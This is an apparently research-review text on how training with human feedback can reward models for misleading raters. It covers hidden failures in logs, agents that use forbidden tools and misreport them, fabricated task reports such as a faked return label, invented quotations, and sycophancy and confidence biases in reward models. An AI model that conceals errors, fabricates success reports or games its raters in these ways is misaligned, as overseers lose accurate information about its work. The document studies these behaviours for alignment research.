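A rater with 10% trust values a silent log at only 0.5, so the agent gets almost no credit for a quiet success. Training therefore favours long logs that the rater would rather not read. These logs remove an average underestimation error of 2.25 but lower true value by half a point.

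Trust above 30% makes things worse, because the agent then does best by skipping NumPy. The rater gives it credit for an installation that never happened. Normal logging is the right choice, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust. It leaves a silent log half the time and an error the other half, while skipping NumPy always leaves a silent log.

At 90% trust, skipping NumPy counts as deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because skipping has a lower true value than installing quietly, and the rater slightly underrates quiet installations but does not underrate skipping. The definition is broader than the word suggests, since the agent here doesn't justify anything.

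Overjustification has a good side. In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, describes it as a sign that something in training works against deception, because rewarding good appearances also rewards an agent for showing the rater what it has done well. Filan adds that a developer worried about hidden failures might gladly accept some wasted effort to be better informed.

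Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds in simulation. They fitted a reward function to a synthetic rater's choices and then computed the best policy for that function. The result matched the theory throughout the first example and in all but four settings of the second. This confirms the algebra but is not evidence about people or language models, because the simulation included neither.

### Why good reasoning is not enough

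These failures can occur even when the rater is careful and sceptical. Suppose that half of the silent logs in the CUDA example conceal a failure, and the rater knows it. Their 50% suspicion is then calibrated, and their value of −2 for a silent log is correct on average. But it is 3 points too high for every hidden failure and 3 points too low for every agent that skipped CUDA. Training compares ways of behaving, so these errors still push the model towards hiding failures and away from skipping CUDA, even though they cancel out on average.

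Emmons gives the extreme case of a robot that works in a room without a camera. A rater may know exactly how often robots do good work in such rooms and still be unable to tell a good run from a bad one. However hard the rater tries to read carefully or resist flattery, the check fails because the evidence is missing.

The problem also doesn't depend on how these raters turn beliefs into choices. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three actions in which no rule for judging appearances puts the best action ahead of both others. The best action usually leads to a good result, but occasionally to a mediocre one that looks different. The second always leads to a bad result that looks exactly like the good one, and the third always leads to the mediocre result. If feedback favours the appearance shared by the good and bad results, the second action wins because it produces that appearance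 every time. If feedback favours the appearance of the mediocre result, the third action wins for the same reason.

It is less clear how far this applies to raters who can see everything but lack the time or skill to check it. Emmons says such cases partly motivated the work, since a system that can calculate further than a person in effect sees facts the person doesn't, but the paper does not formalise them. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment may be one such case, because the students could read every line of a program but not see how it behaved on inputs they never tried. As Lang and colleagues acknowledge, real raters also don't hold beliefs about every possible run. They are more likely to form a rough impression of a few important features.

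### A rater who knows the policy

One objection is that a rater who knew how the agent behaves would not be misled. If the agent always hides its errors, the rater can infer a failure from a silent log and mark it down.

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J in an ideal case, where the rater knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and updates their beliefs perfectly. For example, if the policy that hides errors succeeds half the time, it produces a visible success worth 11 in those cases and a silent log in the rest. The rater values the silent log at −5, so the average is 3, which is the true value. Such a rater could even work out the right average from how the policy performs, without looking at any logs.

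They answer that these assumptions are unrealistic. The correct value of a silent log is −5 if it comes from an agent that hides errors and 1 if it comes from one that skips CUDA, but a rater who compares two logs doesn't normally know which policy produced them. Filan also points out that raters judge logs before training has finished, so even a rational rater's beliefs need not match the final policy.

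Those beliefs also help determine the final policy. Filan describes the difficulty as finding an equilibrium, because a rater who expects deception gets an agent that constantly proves its innocence, while a rater who expects none gets an agent that deceives. In the version of the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success, if training reached the right policy, every silent log would come from an agent that had skipped CUDA, and a rater who learned this would stop suspecting hidden errors. Hiding errors would then have an apparent value of 2, against 1 for skipping, so further training would favour hiding them.

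Emmons and his co-authors considered treating the rater's level of suspicion as something chosen for its effect on the agent rather than for its accuracy, but they have not worked this out in detail. They did study training that accounts for the rater's limited view, which corrects some of these failures but not all.

### Agents whose tool use goes unseen

More recent work examines agents whose users see a final report but not the actions behind it. Li and colleagues trained three small models to answer questions by searching, and also gave them a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. After training that rewarded only task success, the models used the tool and passed the result off as an ordinary search in between 5% and 15% of cases, up from about 0%. The training used no human ratings, but its reward did not depend on how a model found the answer, and neither would a rating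 from someone who saw only the answer.

Several benchmarks test whether existing agents report their work truthfully. *DecepEval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claims a download succeeded after the tool reported that the file does not exist. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents and found that they guessed results, concealed failures and fabricated documents.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a case much like the CUDA example. They asked agents to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the label's file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task, so a developer who used that score as a reward would be training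 agents to fake labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested finished models, so their results cannot show whether human feedback or some other part of training caused the false reports. The rates varied widely among the nine models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, and in one case it reported deleting all the eligible email threads when it had deleted none. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive reports among the runs where the judge, a language model, reached a clear verdict.

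## Which features of an answer make its errors easier to miss?

The evidence that a feature makes raters miss more errors is strongest for confident wording, but most of it comes from one small experiment. For technical language, vagueness and praise, researchers have mostly measured what raters prefer or what reward models score highly, which often differ. In the table, "not shown" means the experiments discussed below did not measure the effect, so it may still exist.

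| Feature | Do raters like it? | Do raters miss more errors because of it? | Do reward models favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | More than hedged wording, but perhaps no more than a plain statement | Probably, on thin evidence | Yes, over hedged wording |
| Technical language | No, if nothing else about the answer changes | No sign of it for factual errors | More than people do |
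| Length and lists | Lists yes, padding no | Not shown | Lists yes, length varies by model |
| Vagueness | No, in one test with expert raters | Not shown | Yes |
| Praise and agreement | Often | Not shown | On some prompts |

### An early experiment on assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers and compared the errors that paid raters reported with those the researchers found themselves. Five language models produced 1,500 answers by summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Some prompts carried a hidden instruction to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in technical language. One group of raters scored the answers' quality, a second marked their errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex they were.

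The raters who marked errors had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers carefully. The table shows how many answers contained a factual error according to each, leaving out answers in which the model refused the task. (The undercounts come from unrounded figures.)

| Tone | Raters reported an error | Researchers found an error | Undercount |
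|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 points |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 points |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 points |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 points |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 points |

The undercount was largest for assertive answers, partly because they had more errors to miss. Dividing the first column by the second corrects for this. Even if every report was right, raters caught only about 9% of the faulty assertive answers, 21% of the faulty ordinary ones and 57% of the faulty cautious ones, so the false positive rates were at least roughly 91%, 79% and 43%. Raters also missed more misrepresentations of the source text in assertive answers, with an undercount of 16.7 points, compared with 10.3 for ordinary answers and 6.0 for cautious ones.

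These figures are uncertain because the samples are small. The 300 answers are spread over five tones, about 60 each, so one answer moves a rate by nearly 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two undercounts is roughly 8 points. The 17-point gap between assertive and cautious answers is about twice that, but the 6-point gap between assertive and ordinary answers could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that raters report more of the errors in cautious answers, but it is weaker evidence that an assertive tone hides errors they would report if the tone were ordinary.

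The errors also differed between tones, because the hidden instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. A clean test of tone would have put the same mistake into both versions.

Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. Some of those reports may have been false alarms from people who took an unsure tone as a sign of error.

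Another part of the same work makes this plausible. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still reported more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error.

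If that is right, pleasing and deflecting are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. A feature that improves the first impression could make raters report fewer errors because they like the answer. Working conditions probably matter too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons annotators may fall back on superficial features and skip careful evaluation.

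### Raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty

In the same experiment, rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The correlation with assertiveness could arise because raters reward an assertive tone or because better answers come across as more assertive. The assertiveness and complexity ratings also overlapped, since people tended to judge simple answers less assertive.

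Hosking and colleagues also offer a little evidence about the effect of training. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this result preliminary.

By contrast, raters comparing answers for actual training data did not favour explicit certainty, though they did penalise explicit doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Expressions of certainty appeared slightly more often in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and in direct comparisons raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with added certainty. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and raters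 chose text containing them less often than either plain text or text expressing certainty.

The two findings can both be true, because an instruction to write with authority changes the whole answer, including how much detail it gives and how it is organised, while a phrase like "I'm 100% certain" may just sound odd.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether such phrases affect the decision to check. Twenty-five people played a trivia game about the capitals of countries they were unlikely to know. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings such as "The answer is" almost as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

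This is fairly direct evidence for one of the two routes to a missed error, that people check less. Removing "I'm not sure" had a large effect, while adding "I'm certain" to a plain statement had little, because people already took the plain statement as confident. A model's answers could therefore receive less scrutiny just because they leave out expressions of doubt, even if they never claim certainty.

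### Hedging and vagueness are different

Hedged and vague claims can both sound cautious, but vague ones make errors easier to miss. Suppose a shop raises a price by 25% and then cuts it by 25%. The claim in "I'm about 70% sure that the price is back where it started" is as specific as it would be without the hedge, so the same calculation shows that it is wrong, and the hedge gives the reader a reason to do that calculation. The vague answer "the price ends up around its earlier level" gives the reader less to check and no reason to check it.

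Hedges can also be tested across many answers. A model's hedging is *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers it marks "70% sure" are right, about 90% of those it marks "90% sure", and so on. Anyone with the correct answers can check this by counting, but a vague claim like "around its earlier level" can't be counted because it can't be clearly marked right or wrong.

There is little evidence on whether raters catch more errors in hedged answers. One source is the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, but the 12.5% error rate for its cautious answers corresponds to only about six faulty answers. The models were also told to give a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" reply, which can encourage vagueness as well as hedging. If the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they made fewer claims, calibrated hedging would not have the same effect.

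The other source is a later stage of the trivia game, in which 25 new players saw complete answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for accepting a right answer, lost one for accepting a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer. In one version, the AI gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 of 50 rounds, and players accepted these 73% of the time. All the hedged answers in that version were also wrong, but players accepted only 9% of them.

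The fall from 73% to 9% is large, but the game's design made a large fall likely. Hedged answers were always wrong, and players could learn this from the feedback. With a real model, many hedged answers are correct, so a hedge is a weaker warning. The players could also judge only the wording, because the researchers had picked capitals that few people know. A paid annotator with a long answer and a search engine can check more than the wording.

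Players who had met the overconfident version kept making worse decisions in later rounds, even after the AI's tone had become reliable again, whereas those who had met an overly modest AI recovered fully. If ordinary users behave the same way, a few confident mistakes early on could affect how they judge later answers.

If raters mark down hedging in both right and wrong answers, training can reduce it in both, and readers of a wrong answer lose the warning that would have prompted them to check it.

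### How reward models treat confidence

Reward models appear to exaggerate the raters' mild dislike of doubt. Zhou and colleagues used a public reward model, trained on the datasets they had searched, to score short openings about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that the plain version should win more than 99% of comparisons, a much stronger preference than the raters' own choices show. However, the openings contained no answer, so they were unlike most of the text the model had learned to score.

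In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a random confidence score to complete answers, from 0 to 3 for low confidence or from 7 to 10 for high, and changed nothing else. Reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it carried a high confidence score, even if raters had rejected that answer. The models picked the worse of two answers much more often when it was marked high confidence and the better one low.

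Raters are unlikely to have taught the models this directly. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no prompts that ask for a confidence score, so the reward models must have generalised from something else in the data.

Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that then led a standard ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left others direct. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at telling right from wrong by 22.6% on average.

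The researchers also checked which confidence label (low, medium or high) each reward model scored highest on a given answer, and whether that label correlated with the answer's correctness. The best correlation was 0.35 and the worst was about zero. None of this involved human raters, so it applies only to the last column of the table at the start.

A reward model's bias against hedging may not reach the model trained on it. Leng and colleagues compared public models before and after training on preferences and found that stated confidence clustered at the high end afterwards. But when Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against one of the reward models with this bias, its stated confidence did not change. Confidence rose only when they added a penalty for long answers. The model then became more overconfident and less accurate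 on open-ended trivia, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The researchers think the penalty removed one easy way to raise the score and pushed training towards another.

The starting policy may explain part of this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before any reinforcement learning, and they were also highly confident when wrong. Training therefore has few low-confidence answers to reinforce, even with better feedback.

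*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces high stated confidence to a small set of components inside the model that do not respond to whether the answer is correct. It suggests that post-training may strengthen this tendency, but leaves it to future work to compare models at different stages of training.

### Jargon, length, lists and vagueness

Comparing answers that have a feature with answers that lack it is not enough to show whether people or reward models favour that feature, because the answers may differ in other ways. Answers full of technical terms, for example, may also be more accurate, longer or better organised. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite its answer to add the feature, for example by replacing everyday words with jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the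 feature.

The comparison uses only the two rewritten versions, not the original answer. GPT-4o may make other changes whenever it rewrites a text, such as polishing the grammar. If only one version had been rewritten, the effects of those changes would be counted as effects of the jargon. Because both were rewritten, these side effects should roughly cancel.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features and used two measures:

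- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which a reward model and the majority of three people disagree about which version is better.

Both are needed because two judges can have the same skew and still disagree about individual pairs. The table gives the average skew of four reward models and the skew of people.

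| Added feature | Reward models pick it | People pick it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

People and reward models mostly agreed about lists, disagreeing on only about 15% of pairs, but they disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. The reward models were close to indifferent to jargon, choosing it 47.5% of the time, while people clearly disliked it and chose it 20.9% of the time. If their choices had been unrelated, those rates would have produced disagreement on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices on the jargon pairs were therefore almost no use for predicting what people would choose.

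People rejected jargon when it was the only difference between two answers, so the reward models' tolerance of it must have another source. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred in 54.4% of cases. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Jargon's slight advantage in this data probably came from other qualities that tended to accompany it, but a reward model trained only on the choices can easily learn to favour the jargon itself.

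A small imbalance in the training data can make a reward model favour a particular format. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every answer with a list, and it picked lists 51% of the time. When they added examples favouring lists, which made up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Nobody in this experiment overlooked an error, so more careful raters would not necessarily remove a bias of this kind, which can arise when a reward model learns from ratings.

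Whether people prefer longer answers depends on the data. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. The preferred answers also had more bold text, more lists and a more affirmative tone. Yet in the rewriting experiment, people picked the longer version only a third of the time, probably because real long answers often contain more information, while GPT-4o was instructed to lengthen the text and change nothing else.

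Reward models can be biased towards long answers or short ones. Fein and colleagues tested them on school mathematics problems, each with a short correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length and a correct solution more than twice as long. The oldest reward model favoured the long solutions. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove this bias but overcorrected, and those models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

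None of these studies tested whether people overlook more mistakes in jargon or in long answers, though the experiment by Hosking and colleagues gives a partial answer for jargon. Raters undercounted factual errors by 14.3 points in technical language and 19.9 points in simple language, so they did no worse with the technical answers. They did overlook repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of technical answers and the raters in only 3.2%. In ordinary answers, the gap was less than 2 points. Repetition may be harder to notice when the sentences are difficult to read, but it is a minor fault compared with a false claim.

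Vagueness seems the feature most likely to hide errors, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may favour vague statements because they are hard to prove wrong and so receive fewer penalties in the training data. If so, the bias would begin with raters who could find nothing definite to object to. A simpler explanation is that broad answers look complete, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

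The researchers also tested only one kind of vagueness. They prompted GPT-4o to touch on many aspects of a topic without going into any of them, so they were mostly comparing breadth with depth. The questions were about research on language processing, and three of the researchers judged the answers themselves because ordinary raters lacked the background. Experts who know what a detailed answer should contain are probably the least likely to be satisfied with a vague one. The most important open question for deflection is how raters without that knowledge would judge the same pairs.

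### Praise and agreement

Research on sycophancy began with factual questions. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, became the standard reference. Fein and colleagues summarise it as showing that preference models often favour an answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. Hosking and colleagues cite it for the finding that optimising for preferences can make models less truthful by making them more sycophantic.

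Fein and colleagues repeated this kind of test on their five reward models, using only questions for which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored it above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases. The newer models mostly did better than the oldest one, but one recent model still reached 58%. Like Shapira and colleagues' reward gaps for agreement, these figures measure scores, not what people notice.

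Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the largest experiment with people, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). It concerns personal advice, where sycophancy means endorsing what the user did. The researchers first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

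Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight rounds of chat. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also had more trust in the sycophantic models' competence and integrity, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return.

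People liked the sycophantic replies, but it is harder to tell whether they also scrutinised them less. Participants who read an endorsement felt more "in the right" than those who read criticism, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in the real ones, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. If the forum's verdict was correct, those in the imagined conflicts had accepted a wrong answer, which looks like a missed error.

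But the error in this experiment was the endorsement itself. No participant read the same wrong verdict without the agreement, so the results cannot show that agreement makes a given mistake harder to find. People in the other group also read an argument against their own behaviour, which may have persuaded them and caused part of the difference. A neutral reply would have helped to separate the two effects, but Cheng and colleagues did not include one because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

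In the first experiment, the researchers came closer to a proper test by also varying the style, giving the same kind of verdict in either a warm, human tone or a neutral, machine-like one. The warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warmth isn't the same as praise, but the result counts against the idea that a friendly manner alone lowers people's guard.

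The ratings of objectivity are the most suggestive evidence of weaker scrutiny. According to Stanford's own account of the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants called the sycophantic and critical models objective at the same rate. They evidently did not notice that the sycophantic models were taking their side. The wording may have made this harder to notice, since the models seldom told users outright that they were right. For example, one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model replied in measured, academic language that the behaviour seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

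However, equal objectivity ratings can support either reading. If sycophancy worked by making advice seem more impartial, the sycophantic models should have scored higher for objectivity. They scored higher for quality and trust but not for objectivity, which fits greater liking at least as well as weaker checking. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. They may have checked less because they trusted its neutrality, or people who already accepted the verdict may have been more inclined to call it objective. To tell which, an experimenter would need to record checking, such as whether people questioned the advice or sought a second opinion.

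In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This suggests another way agreement could hide a mistake, since even a close reader may not notice what such a reply leaves out. Similarly, a rater can't see failures in a log if the agent has discarded the errors.

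## Does training on human feedback make models better at misleading raters?

Training on human feedback made models better at misleading raters in the best-known experiment on this question, in which Wen and colleagues trained language models on a reading task and a programming task. People then accepted many more of the models' wrong answers, although the models were right no more often than before. Chandna and colleagues later found that the reading model had seldom seen enough of the text to answer correctly. When they gave a newer model the whole text, training made it much more accurate. The original result is therefore better evidence about training that cannot reward correct answers than about training on human feedback in general.

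### The tasks, the rewards and the raters

The reading task comes from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Each question has four options, and Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program.

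Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers first taught each one its task from examples. They then trained the reading model twice, once with a general reward model that had learned from 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, and once with a task-specific reward model that had learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The programming model's reward was the stand-in for student raters described earlier, which checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

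To judge the results, the researchers hired 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. Those who remained were probably harder to fool than average.

Readers had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. All of them rated their confidence that the answer was correct in steps of 25%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts, never judged the same question twice, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

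Each comparison used 250 questions, but the false positive rate covers only the roughly 100 that the model got wrong both before and after training.

### What the raters accepted

Approval and the false positive rate rose in all three training runs. The approval column gives the change in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater errors before | Rater errors after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
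|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions, so the standard error of a before-and-after difference is roughly 7 points, and rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance. The two reading rows share a starting model, whose false positive rate was 46.7% in one and 41.0% in the other, which gives some idea of how much the rate varies with the choice of questions and raters.

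Error rates rose for most people, so a few gullible ones did not cause the increase either. The rates went up for 76% of readers in the run with the general reward model, 71% in the run with the task-specific one, and 90% of the programmers. But there were only ten programmers, and their result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading run).

Correctness hardly moved. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, a figure that *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behaviour, sets against the 9.4-point rise in approval. These numbers are enough to work out which answers gained the extra approval. A rater can make two kinds of error, approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so

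approval + rater errors = share of right answers + 2 × share of answers that are wrong but approved

With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points, rater errors rose by 7.4, and the share of right answers fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were wrong but approved must therefore have risen by 9.3 points, nearly the whole gain in approval.

If correctness stayed exactly flat in the other two runs, the same calculation gives about 14 points for programming, which is again the whole gain, and about 11 points for the task-specific reward model. Approval rose by only 6 points in the reward-model run, so raters must also have approved fewer of the correct answers.

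The readers also marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. Among the programmers, the shift was mostly to 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure".

### How wrong answers got past the raters

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. Before training, they were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about what redirecting funds towards open-access journals could do. The starting model chose the wrong option and gave a loose argument about publishers' budgets. The trained model chose the same option but supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage, including named researchers, dates and sums of money. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as the reason.

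Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers supported the same option throughout, and the flaws in their reasoning were subtler. Some arguments relied on selected lines that really were in the passage, so a rater who looked them up would have found them.

Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first one. In one pair, only the trained model's program fooled the rater, even though it passed 26.8% of the official tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%.

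Another problem concerns a clerk who sells cinema tickets for 25 roubles and starts with no change. Customers pay with notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must decide whether the clerk can serve the whole queue. The starting model's program looked back at the notes of the previous two customers, and the rater quickly saw that this could fail at the front of the queue, where there are no previous customers. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such obvious flaw. The rater wrote five tests and accepted the program when it passed them all.

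The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters found them harder to follow and had to rely on tests instead. These tests were as easy as the two that the model was rewarded for passing.

These effects did not come from raters checking less. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs.

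The time limits probably contributed. To read a typical passage in three minutes, a person would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, so the readers could only skim or search. The programmers used nearly all of their ten minutes. The limits also make time a weaker measure of the readers' effort, since people who always use all their time may still read more or less carefully.

### Would any training have done the same?

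Training might make a model's remaining mistakes harder to find regardless of the reward, for instance by removing the obvious ones. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for true correctness during training, then having people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the earlier reward.

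On the reading task, this reward did not improve the model's explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. The programmers became more confident and better calibrated. This control is the best evidence in the study that the blind spots in the reward caused the rise in missed errors.

Rewarding correctness can also make answers harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded only a correct final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training.

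People given 45 seconds per solution judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. This training used no human feedback. Without a control, therefore, a rise in rater errors after training on human feedback doesn't show that the feedback was responsible.

### The missing story

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study. When they reran its code, they found that after training, the reading model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model released with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

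They traced this to the code that prepared the stories, which cut each one off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The model therefore usually had to answer questions about parts it had never seen. To find out how often this mattered, they gave GPT-4o both versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the answer. It was not enough in about 86–88% of cases. GPT-4o seems a reasonable judge of this, since it picked the correct option more than 90% of the time when it had the full story.

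The two reward models had even less information. While the policy was training, they scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any of the story. They therefore could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and could only favour arguments that resembled those people had liked or accepted before.

This changes what the reading result means. The model started at about 52% accuracy on questions where guessing gives 50%, and the reward had almost no way to encourage correct reading, so only the argument was left to improve. Right and wrong answers in the same style earned about the same reward, so training selected for style alone.

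The control that rewarded true correctness does not remove this problem, because a model could do better on two-option questions by learning what kind of option tends to be right, without using the story. Wen and colleagues took the rise in correctness in that control as a sign that their training code worked.

The programming run had a milder version of the fault. Roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions were cut off at 384 tokens, and the programs were limited to the same length. A length limit may push a model towards dense code, which could explain why the programs became harder to read. It is less likely to explain why they passed the raters' tests, because the two-test reward accounts for that directly. In a version of the critique posted on the LessWrong forum on 1 December 2025, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts accounted for most of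 the programming result.

### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with a general reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can take in about 4,000 tokens, with Llama 3.1, which can take in about 128,000, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of after, and rewrote both models' instructions.

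In the original run, training raised the reward while accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. This is *reward hacking*, in which training raises the reward while the thing it is supposed to measure gets worse. The reward hacking disappeared in the corrected run, where training raised both the reward and accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%.

Besides repairing a fault, the new instructions probably made it less rewarding to invent quotations, one of the tricks that had worked on people in the original study. The instructions describe a checker that compares each quotation with the story and labels it as verified or unverified, and they tell the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Ordinary raters don't usually have such a checker.

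To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers ran another version with the new model and instructions but the same cuts to the text as before. The policy saw only the start of each story, and the reward model saw none of it. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the difference in accuracy.

But the reward hacking did not come back. This counts against the critique's own summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, because removing the text again should then have restored the problem. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent it, and the researchers did not test the two separately. They argue that the original finding looks fragile either way, since it would depend on an older model or on details of the prompts.

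Their definition of reward hacking also misses some cases, because it requires both that the reward rise and that accuracy fall. A model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose, and the fall in the original run was less than 2 points. A model could stay at 50% accuracy, learn to argue more persuasively and mislead more people without meeting this definition, and only a test with human raters would reveal it.

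Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain the programming model, or retrain with the task-specific reward model. They expect that reward model to have the same fault because it was never given the story either. Each of their runs needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget.

They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they question how often it happens when the feedback comes from paid annotators, and they think this experiment provides little evidence about that.

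### Was the limited information part of the design?

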